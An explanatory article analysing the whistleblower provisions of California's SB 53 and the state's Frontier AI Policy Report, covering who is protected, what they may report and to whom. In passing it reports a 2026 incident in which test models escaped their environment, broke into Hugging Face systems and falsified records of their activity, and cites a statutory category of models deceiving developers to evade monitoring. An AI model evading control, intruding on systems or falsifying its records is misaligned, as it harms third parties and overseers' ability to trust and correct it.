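# California's SB 53 and the Frontier AI Policy Report: Whistleblower Protections for Catastrophic AI Risk

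## What did the California Report on Frontier AI Policy say about whistleblowers?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people, usually employees, who report wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. California already had a general whistleblower law when it passed a specific one for companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. One part of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (the "transparency act"), requires developers to publish safety information and report dangerous incidents. Another part adds sections to the state's Labor Code that protect certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

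Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, a group of academics he had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (the Report; Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The Report listed whistleblower protections among the "key instruments" for making AI companies more transparent. The bill's author presented SB 53 as building on the Report, and journalists have since measured the law against it, so the exact wording of its passage on whistleblowers (section 3.3, little more than a page) matters a good deal.

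### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have let employees report non-compliance to the state's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept rules without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his further objection that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, regardless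 of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists the people who would supply the missing analysis: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li was not a neutral choice, since she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and argued, as Fortune (2024) noted, that it would harm American innovation.

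The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which released a draft in March 2025, took comments until 8 April and published the final Report on 17 June. CalMatters (2025) summarized the draft's advice on whistleblowers in one line, which said that lawmakers should consider enacting rules to protect them. Wiener told CalMatters that his office was considering which recommendations to include in SB 53.

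SB 53 was already a whistleblower bill by then. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the early version as setting "baseline whistleblower protections" for employees who warn the authorities or their managers. The transparency duties came later, on 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final Report. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the working group with the new provisions and says the bill "retains" its whistleblower protections. The Report therefore supplied much of the model for the transparency act, but the whistleblower sections had a separate, earlier origin, and the Report could at most support them or change their details.

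The transparency act applies to frontier developers, meaning persons who have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model with broad training data) using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, have additional duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days. It must also not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines, roughly, as the risk of a single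 incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces such risks. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send OES summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months. It faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. As of 26 January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI counted as large.

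### The gap in existing law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who tell a government agency or a superior about something they have reasonable cause to believe breaks a state, federal or local law. It also bars employers from adopting policies that would stop such reports. The California Department of Industrial Relations adds in its notice to workers that an employer may not retaliate against someone who refuses to take part in an illegal act, and that an employer who retaliates may have to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. Staff at AI companies in California had these rights before SB 53.

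Employees lacked protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. This may be reckless and contradict what the company has told the public, yet violate no statute. In that case, an engineer who reported it to the state would have had no claim under section 1102.5 if the company fired her. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that the section doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

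Two episodes in 2024 had made this a practical problem as well as a legal one. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) recounts that OpenAI faced a backlash in May for pressing departing employees to sign sweeping non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which would have barred them from criticising the company even over facts already public. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI's safety staff in February, told a Senate hearing in September that anyone who refused to sign would "lose all the equity you had in the company". According to the San Francisco Public Press, he also said that the agreement forbade signers to reveal that it existed.

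In June 2024 Saunders and other current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking companies to end practices that discourage whistleblowing. Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, later commented on the working group's draft. CalMatters describes the letter as a call for whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events. The Report addresses both ideas, and Section 3.3 cites the letter in its opening paragraph.

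The transparency act has since closed part of the gap by requiring large frontier developers to comply with their published frameworks. Breaching a framework is now illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach. The section still does not cover dangers that the framework never addressed.

### Section 3.3, question by question

Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. They use the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers government employees, to outline the choices a legislature would face in writing such protections for AI developers.

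The California Report on Frontier AI Policy first considers whom whistleblower laws should protect. Most existing laws cover all of an organisation's employees, though the federal government has separate statutes for soldiers and for intelligence staff. For AI, the report identifies one "central question", whether protection should extend to further parties such as contractors. It says wider coverage may bring more accountability but also costs more, because developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. It does not say whether the added accountability would justify the cost.

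The California Report on Frontier AI Policy leans more clearly toward broadening what whistleblowers can report with legal protection. Its survey of laws in several jurisdictions, including the United States and the European Union, finds that many protections concentrate on violations of law. Such laws miss cases like the safety-policy example. The report says policymakers "may consider" covering a broader range of activities, and could borrow the idea of "good faith" reporting on risks from fields such as cybersecurity. Under a good-faith standard, the person must honestly believe in the danger but need not prove that a violation took place.

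The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also discusses who should receive whistleblowers' reports. Section 3.3 mentions a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients, through secure and perhaps anonymous channels. It cites the European Union's AI Act, which builds on the EU's general whistleblower directive and gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. The section favors a clear procedure because it serves accountability and also helps address two concerns that companies could share, the disclosure of trade secrets and the misuse of information "to compromise safety and security". An employee who worries about a model's skill with pathogens, for example, may have to describe that skill to report it, so it matters a good deal who reads the description.

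The California Report on Frontier AI Policy discusses existing whistleblower law briefly and rather oddly. It cites a 2023 executive order in which Newsom told state agencies to review their existing powers, and suggests that existing authority could also cover AI whistleblowing. It notes that public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, although private companies build most foundation models, and that public-sector rules may sometimes cover private employees when the government buys AI from their employer. The discussion doesn't mention section 1102.5, the state law that already applied to nearly everyone it was concerned with.

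### How strong the advice was

The executive summary of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy gives a firmer impression of the report's position on whistleblower protections than section 3.3 supports. In the summary, Principle 6 lists these protections with third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key instruments of transparency. According to the text below it, clear protections "can enable" more openness than developers' own disclosures provide. The summary endorses whistleblower protections without specifying their design, and section 3.3 mostly presents options for it.

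The restraint seems deliberate. Elsewhere in the Report, the working group writes "we recommend", for example when it tells policymakers to choose legal thresholds that match their aims, and it plainly warns against thresholds based on a developer's size alone. Section 3.3 contains no such recommendation or warning. The guiding principles at the end of the transparency chapter cover privacy, security, trade secrets, free speech and innovation, but not whistleblowing. The Report also says it takes no position for or against particular legislation. Kokotajlo had told CalMatters that the March draft seemed like progress but that he wanted more specific proposals, and the final text contains few on whistleblowers.

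In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues state that they deliberately leave aside enforcement and the interplay with non-disclosure agreements, while calling both "essential considerations" in the design of whistleblower policy. This is a large omission because OpenAI's exit agreements bound departing employees by contract and threatened their equity, and the report gives legislators no guidance on such agreements.

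In SB 53's findings, the legislature credits the working group with "sound principles". Another finding, which Tech Policy Press quotes, repeats Principle 6 almost word for word but omits third-party evaluations from the list. Amendments in September 2025 had also removed the bill's requirement for independent audits.

Press accounts have tended to make the panel's advice sound firmer than it is. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers* (2025) fairly summarized Principle 6 when it reported that the panel was urging lawmakers to give developers' employees whistleblower protections. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the Report when it wrote that the panel "recommended shielding all employees, contractors and third parties" to secure "stronger accountability benefits". The working group used that last phrase in saying that broader coverage *may*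 provide such benefits "but also imposes greater cost", and it did not recommend that coverage. The newspaper's comparison table also overstates the Report by listing protection for any employee or contractor who reports any safety risk as a panel recommendation.

The newspaper's argument is stronger for ordinary employees. Section 3.3 treats covering all employees as the norm and raises doubts only about covering people who aren't employees. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk only when they come from "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That is narrower than anything the working group discussed, though it never formally advised against it.

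### What commenters asked for and what the final text took up

The working group received more than 60 submissions on its draft. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, writing in their own names, submitted *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). They welcomed the draft's section on whistleblowers and proposed three changes to it.

Their main worry was a phrase about conduct that poses a risk and also violates company policies. A reader could take it to mean that the law should protect reports of lawful but dangerous conduct only if the company had broken its own rules. They argued that such a law would reward companies for having weak rules, since a company with no safety policy could never violate one. They suggested dropping or qualifying the phrase and pointing to the test in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, under which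 the employee must reasonably believe that the disclosure shows a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The final Report keeps the phrase and does not add the federal test. It does not make a policy violation a condition of protection, so the harm may be slight, but the ambiguity remains. SB 53 uses nearly the same wording as the federal test but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk.

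They also asked the working group to describe section 1102.5, saying that without this description, readers could not tell which new protections would add something and which would repeat rights employees already had. The final text does not mention the section. Finally, they asked for a concrete proposal for what the state should do with the reports it receives, such as a secure government hotline or office with procedures for sharing and acting on the information. The final text includes the general sentence about a clear process but no hotline.

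Section 6 of the Report, which summarises the feedback, acknowledges that commenters wanted a fuller discussion of whistleblower protections and "their relationship to existing protections". Added references to protections for non-employees are the only listed change that concerns whistleblowers, and Bullock and Arnold had not asked for them. As far as the published text shows, none of their three proposals were adopted.

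The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group that surveys employees of frontier AI companies about reporting, assessed the final version in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. It praises the working group for considering more than violations of law and for a good-faith threshold, but argues that the rest falls short of the EU's whistleblower directive. Both the praise and the criticism treat section 3.3 as a set of firm proposals, which it mostly is not, but several of the criticisms still hold.

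The strongest argument concerns contractors. The EU directive already covers suppliers, shareholders, board members and unpaid advisers, and it requires companies with more than 50 employees to run internal reporting channels. The group argues that most of the AI companies in question already comply with it in Europe, so opening the same channels to Californian contractors should cost them little. This is a good reply to the working group's point about the cost of extra channels. It is a weaker reply to the concern about trade secrets, which grows with the number of people who may report. The group adds that wider coverage in Europe has not led to an overwhelming number of reports, but it cites only one source, from 2021, on the experience of companies there.

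The AI Whistleblower Initiative is also right that section 3.3 never discusses going public. The EU directive protects people who do so when other channels fail, whereas the working group considered only reports to the company or the state. The Report also does not propose deadlines for answering a whistleblower, which the directive sets at seven days and three months, or any duty to train staff in their rights. On training, the Initiative cites its own survey, in which one insider at an American company described being poorly informed about the employer's procedures and uncomfortable asking. The Initiative gives no sample size, so the remark illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is. The Initiative also criticizes weak penalties and how much a whistleblower must prove, but these are matters of enforcement, which the working group had explicitly set aside.

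In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill quoted at length the case in section 3.3 for protecting people who report risks even when no law has been broken, and stated that the bill took these recommendations into account. It did not quote the passage on contractors. Wiener's July version of the bill had protected contractors, but amendments in early September removed that protection. As the analysis notes, outside testers and auditors are therefore not protected under the whistleblower sections.

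## Who does SB 53 protect, for reporting what, and to whom?

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in three sections of the Labor Code. Section 1107, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces, defines the terms. Section 1107.1, also on FindLaw, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports certain dangers or violations of the transparency act to anyone on a short list of recipients. Developers also may not use a policy or contract to prevent such reports.

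SB 53 protects safety staff who foresee a catastrophe. Subdivision (j) of section 1107.1 also preserves every other employee's right under section 1102.5 to report a breach of the transparency act.

### Which employees, at which companies

The employer must be a frontier developer. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, but that count is out of date and may have been too low even then. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the whole act, shows that a developer's revenue includes that of any company under common control with it. xAI shares an owner with SpaceX and the social network X, so it probably counted as large in January. As of December 2026, Anthropic and Google almost certainly qualify as large frontier developers, and Meta probably does. These are inferences from the size of the companies and their models,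 because the act creates no public register and developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

Within such a company, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Section 1107 lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
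- A catastrophic risk, defined below, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear who counts as "responsible" for such risks. The Institute for Law & AI describes a narrow reading that covers only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk. A broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help keep model weights from being stolen. The Institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

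Two details of the text favour the broad reading. The Labor Code definition covers a theft of model weights that damages only property, whereas the transparency act's definition of a critical safety incident requires death or injury. Ordinary security work therefore fits the Labor Code definition more easily. Under the act's terms, courts should also construe it liberally. An employee who relied on these arguments would still be taking a risk.

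The definition excludes contractors, board members and outside testers because they are not "employees". The Institute suggests that a contractor who works full-time and long-term for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee. It also notes that the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law, which could exclude a company's staff elsewhere.

Whether SB 53 protects former employees is also uncertain. A developer may not enter into a contract, including an employment contract, that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. But neither section mentions former employees, and OpenAI's exit agreements bound people who were leaving the company.

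### Dangers that break no law

A covered employee may report information if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. FindLaw gives the definition of that term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a foundation model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

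- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, from the lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

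Under Section 1107.2, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage. This only keeps a share-price crash from counting towards the $1 billion threshold, because the whistleblower sections mention property only in the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The San Francisco Public Press instead took it to mean that whistleblowers could not sue over lost stock value.

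Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the federal exclusion, using the example of atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but did lasting damage to people's health. Under a separate clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. This may matter because the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

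The whistleblower sections cover more models than the transparency act does. The act's definition of catastrophic risk is limited to frontier models, those above the computing threshold. Their definition, in the Labor Code, applies to any foundation model, so a covered employee at a frontier developer can also report a danger from one of its smaller models.

SB 53 requires whistleblowers to have reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material, but not to prove it. This is the usual test in California, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it friendly to whistleblowers. Critics have overstated the burden. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause, and Luskin writes that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk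 is foreseeable and material. Still, an employee needs reasonable grounds for thinking that a new kind of system could injure more than 50 people at once, which few people can estimate with any confidence. The Institute expects this uncertainty to discourage some employees from reporting.

### Breaches of the transparency act

Covered employees may also report any breach of the transparency act, with no casualty threshold. Other employees can do the same under section 1102.5. The two levels of protection look like this:

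| What the employee reports | Covered employee | Any other employee |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Protected by section 1107.1 | No protection under either section |
| A breach of the transparency act | Protected by sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |

The right to report breaches extends to every duty in the transparency act, including the rule that a large frontier developer must publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so employees can now correct their company's public claims about safety, at least in reports to the government, as the Institute for Law & AI observes.

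Section 1102.5(g), as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), exempts employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. Section 1107.1 contains no such exemption, so an employee whose evidence consists of confidential test results has a stronger claim under that section if she counts as a covered employee.

### Who may receive a report

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who takes her concern to the Attorney General or to federal authorities. Inside the company, it protects her if she tells someone she answers to, or a fellow covered employee who has the power to investigate, uncover or fix the problem. Covered employees may also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

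Luskin finds it unclear whether the law means the Attorney General of California or of the United States. The rest of the act suggests California's, because it requires the Attorney General to report every year to the state legislature on what covered employees have disclosed. The question hardly affects employees, since the law also protects reports to federal authorities, which would include the US Attorney General. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both leave open whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Luskin notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, expressly protects disclosures to Congress.

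SB 53's list of recipients for an employee's warning about a catastrophic risk leaves out OES, even though OES receives companies' incident reports. It also leaves out company lawyers and compliance officers, unless they are covered employees or have authority over the person reporting. Section 1102.5 is broader, protecting reports of illegality to any government or law enforcement agency, including OES, and to any colleague with authority to investigate.

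Neither section lists journalists or the public. The Institute notes that SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

### Three cases

Suppose a safety researcher tests an unreleased model and concludes that it could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Her job is to assess this risk, so even the narrow reading covers her. An unreleased model can qualify because the definition includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. She needs reasonable grounds to think that the help is expert-level, that it goes beyond what is publicly available, and that more than 50 people could be hurt in one attack.

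Her employer's best argument would probably be that a model kept inside the company does not yet pose a "specific and substantial" danger. She could point to the planned release or the risk of theft or misuse by insiders, and her case would be stronger if the launch date were close. She could take her concern to her manager or the Attorney General, but section 1107.1 would not protect her if she took it to a newspaper.

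An engineer who builds data pipelines and has no safety duties probably isn't a covered employee. Suppose he reads in the company's published framework that outside experts test every model before release, and he knows that they didn't test the last one. A large frontier developer may not make materially false statements about its compliance with its framework, so section 1102.5 protects him if he reports this to a superior or to any government agency. The act excuses statements that the company made reasonably and in good faith, but even if this statement is excused, he keeps his protection so long as he had reasonable cause to believe there was a breach. If he learned of the first researcher's pathogen results instead, and the company had broken no rule, neither section would protect him for reporting them.

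A contracted tester might see both problems. If she is a freelancer, she has no protection for reporting either one unless a court decides that she is really an employee. If a testing firm employs her, the firm probably cannot legally punish her for telling the state about the developer's false statement, because Section 1102.5 does not require the violation to be the employer's own. The section also treats some "client employers", broadly businesses that take workers from a labour contractor, as employers, so it might bind the developer too if she came through a staffing agency.

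None of this helps her report the pathogen results if the company has broken no law. Her lawyer could argue that section 1107 covers her because it refers to "an employee" without specifying whose. But the legislature removed contractors from the bill shortly before passing it, so a court would probably reject the argument.

### Does protection begin only after harm?

The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 protects whistleblowers for only four types of critical safety incident, three of which require that someone has already died or been injured. Its comparison table lists whistleblowing before harm occurs as "Not protected". Senator Wiener told the newspaper that he thought protection applied "before or after" harm. The Institute for Law & AI likewise reads the law as protecting employees who raise concerns before concrete harm occurs.

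The text supports Wiener and the Institute. The phrase "critical safety incident" appears in the definition of a covered employee, not in section 1107.1. There it describes the employee's job, and an employee can be responsible for the *risk* of an incident that never happens. What an employee may report depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns harm that a model "will" contribute to. Employees can also report breaches before any harm occurs, since a false statement is unlawful as soon as the company publishes it. Luskin makes a similar mistake when she objects that a concern should not have to result in a critical safety incident before an employee can report it.

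The newspaper's criticism does hold for smaller dangers. Suppose an employee fears a loss of control that might kill two people. The danger is below the catastrophic threshold, and the company does not have to report a loss of control to OES until someone has died or been injured. Unless the company has broken some other rule, SB 53 does not protect the employee if she warns of the danger beforehand. If the accident happens and the company conceals it, she may report the concealment. The Institute likewise complains that SB 53 does not protect people who warn of critical safety incidents as such, even inside the company.

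### Would the law have protected a warning about the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. In August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

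That threshold governs what the company must report, not what an employee may report. Mission Local writes that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. In a hypothetical case, a security engineer saw that activity and wrote to the Attorney General in June.

If the engineer counted as a covered employee, the type of danger would have qualified, since the models were evading control and could carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. The required scale of harm would have been harder to show. Warning that the test environment was insecure and that models might reach the internet would probably not have been enough, but she might well have been protected if she had warned that the same models could get into a hospital network or a power grid, with reasons for expecting mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The limited harm at Hugging Face would not have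 disqualified her report, because protection depends on what she had reasonable cause to believe when she made it.

An employee outside the safety and security teams would have been protected only for reporting what they had reasonable cause to believe was a breach of law. They might have reported that OpenAI had departed from its published framework or had failed to report a critical safety incident. The incident might have counted as critical because the models had deceived their developer. Mission Local cites an independent investigation by the research nonprofit METR, which found that the models had falsified some records of their activity. OES evidently did not regard the incident as reportable, but an employee who mistakenly believed it was could still have had reasonable cause. After the intrusion, employees might also have reported a suspected violation of computer-crime law. Protection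 would have been much less secure for a warning in June that OpenAI might break some law in July, since section 1102.5 protects information that "discloses a violation".

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security. This would also help whistleblowers, because a failure to monitor would breach the transparency act and any employee could then report it.

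### Whether the limits are reasonable

Critics object most to the casualty threshold. Taken literally, it denies protection to an employee who expects a model to kill 50 people, since the law requires more than 50. The Institute for Law & AI calls such a threshold unprecedented. It also objects to the single-incident rule, under which a model that threatened hundreds of people in different ways and at different times might not qualify. Another complaint is that the definition excludes an enormous cyberattack if criminals supervise the model that carries it out, but includes help with a biological weapon even when a human asks for it. It is hard to see why an employee should be free to warn about the weapon but not the cyberattack.

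One argument for limiting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees is that their reports will be better informed, an advantage the Institute itself acknowledges. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that wider access would let more people use the protections unfairly against companies, and that trade secrets also needed protecting. The first argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify excluding contractors, because a contracted tester who has spent weeks looking for dangerous behaviour in a model may know more about the danger than most of the safety team.

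SB 53's defenders can also say that it protects reports of conduct that isn't necessarily illegal. Wiener called this a "very bold new step" and the first such protection he was aware of. It is new compared with section 1102.5, but the San Francisco Public Press pointed out in response that other laws had done it for years. One is California's own health care law, which protects workers and patients who report unsafe conditions.

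New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 on nearly every point. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk. New York's frontier AI law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, leaves whistleblower protection to that general law. A contracted tester covered by New York law could therefore safely report the pathogen results that a contracted tester in California could not.

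The San Francisco Public Press says the aviation, rail and motor vehicle industries all protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard. That overstates the protection in aviation. The federal aviation whistleblower statute (49 U.S.C. 42121) covers contractors' employees, but it protects only reports of violations of aviation safety law. This restriction matters less in aviation than it would in AI, because aviation has detailed safety rules and a serious hazard will usually break one of them. AI developers have few binding safety rules beyond the frameworks they write for themselves, so their employees are more likely to come across a danger that breaks no law.

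## What happens after an employee makes a report?

A covered employee can report her concern to the company or to the authorities, and SB 53 does not require her to go to the company first. If she uses a large frontier developer's internal channel, the company must keep her informed about what it does in response, but the state has no such duty when she reports to it.

### The internal channel

Only large frontier developers have to run an internal reporting channel. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the rules. A covered employee reports her concern anonymously, and the company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. To do this, it needs a messaging tool that keeps her anonymous. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The Institute for Law & AI considers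 this the channel's most important feature because it gives the board an accurate picture of what worries employees.

If the employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report with that person. The section does not forbid the company from sharing it, though, and it has no rule for an accused executive who runs the reporting channel and reads every report on arrival.

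A company that let this happen would have trouble calling its process "reasonable", as the section requires, but the section doesn't define the word. The Institute worries about channels run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also notes that the section sets no confidentiality procedure and does not expressly bar a company from trying to find out who wrote a report. Finding out may not be hard. For example, if only covered employees can use the channel and only four of them saw the test results described in a report, the company can narrow the author down to those four.

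The Institute also found that the standard for using the channel is lower than the standard for protection. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but Section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for the belief. For example, an employee who honestly suspects that a model is sabotaging its own safety tests, but has little evidence, may report this anonymously. If her manager guesses who she is and fires her, a court could find her suspicion unreasonable and reject her claim under that section.

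SB 53 does not require companies to open the reporting channel to employees it does not cover. The Institute reads section 1102.5 as protecting anyone who uses the channel to report a breach of law, because such reports go to people with authority to investigate. Opening the channel to all staff would also make covered employees harder to identify.

METR (2026), in a guide to frontier AI laws, suggests consulting a lawyer even before using an internal channel, and points to a legal defence fund that helps with fees. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), gives some support for this caution. It reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. This is partly because most whistleblowers start inside the company, as they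 did in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, according to AIWI. The difference still suggests that reporting internally adds some risk, although the two groups are not strictly comparable and neither comes from the AI industry.

### What companies have published about their channels

SB 53 does not require companies to publish how their channels work. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, invites employees to report anything that might break a law or company policy, or create a serious health or safety risk to customers, society or OpenAI. Employees can report anonymously, and the policy prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. Its terms are more generous than SB 53's because they set no casualty threshold and do not require reasonable cause, but an employee would probably find the policy harder to enforce than a statute.

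OpenAI has run an anonymous "Integrity Line" since April 2024. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some issues go to the board's audit committee. Because the legal team is involved, the Institute's worry about in-house lawyers applies at least in part. OpenAI confirms that employees may go to the California Attorney General, but it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Section 1107.1 has no trade-secret exemption, so a covered employee need not let that distinction limit what she tells the Attorney General.

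Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not released. Reports go through an outside tool to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern him. An obvious weakness is that a report of a breach may reflect badly on the officer who receives it, even when it does not accuse him. However, outside evaluators seem able to use the channel, which is more than SB 53 requires, and Anthropic has committed to reviewing how well the policy works.

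Less is public about the other companies. Google told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing. xAI said its policy was not public. In December 2025, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta among the companies that had published nothing or only fragments.

### Reports to the state

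The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline existed long before SB 53. *Labor Code section 1102.7*, as published by Public.Law, requires the office to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. Officials must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during the initial review, so the Institute for Law & AI is too pessimistic when it writes that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements.

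The confidentiality guarantee covers only the initial review, and the legislature wrote it for calls about violations of law or of a company's duties to shareholders, investors or employees. SB 53 lets covered employees use the same hotline to report catastrophic risks, but does not specify whether the same confidentiality applies.

The act, which AGORA reproduces, also governs what officials may do with a report. A covered employee's report is exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain it through a records request. The Attorney General or OES may send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but the list does not include the employee's confidentiality.

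SB 53's public records exemption mentions only covered employees. Other staff, who report breaches under section 1102.5, would have to rely on the state's general exemption for complaints to the Attorney General and records of his investigations.

From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of covered employees' reports. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and here the act does forbid him to compromise an employee's confidentiality. It will leave out reports from employees who aren't covered and any his office hasn't reviewed, so it may understate how much staff are telling the state. With so few companies involved, he may not be able to publish much more than the number of reports without revealing who made one.

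Officials may not understand the reports they receive. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* cites an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more distrustful than their colleagues, but the worry is reasonable. Hirst and Hossain reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed how to triage information about AI incidents among the design choices facing California.

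### When the danger breaks no law

The safety researcher in the earlier example finds that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. She might report this to the Attorney General even though her company has broken no rule. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such a case, and that OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. In January 2026, the institute added that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over such risks either.

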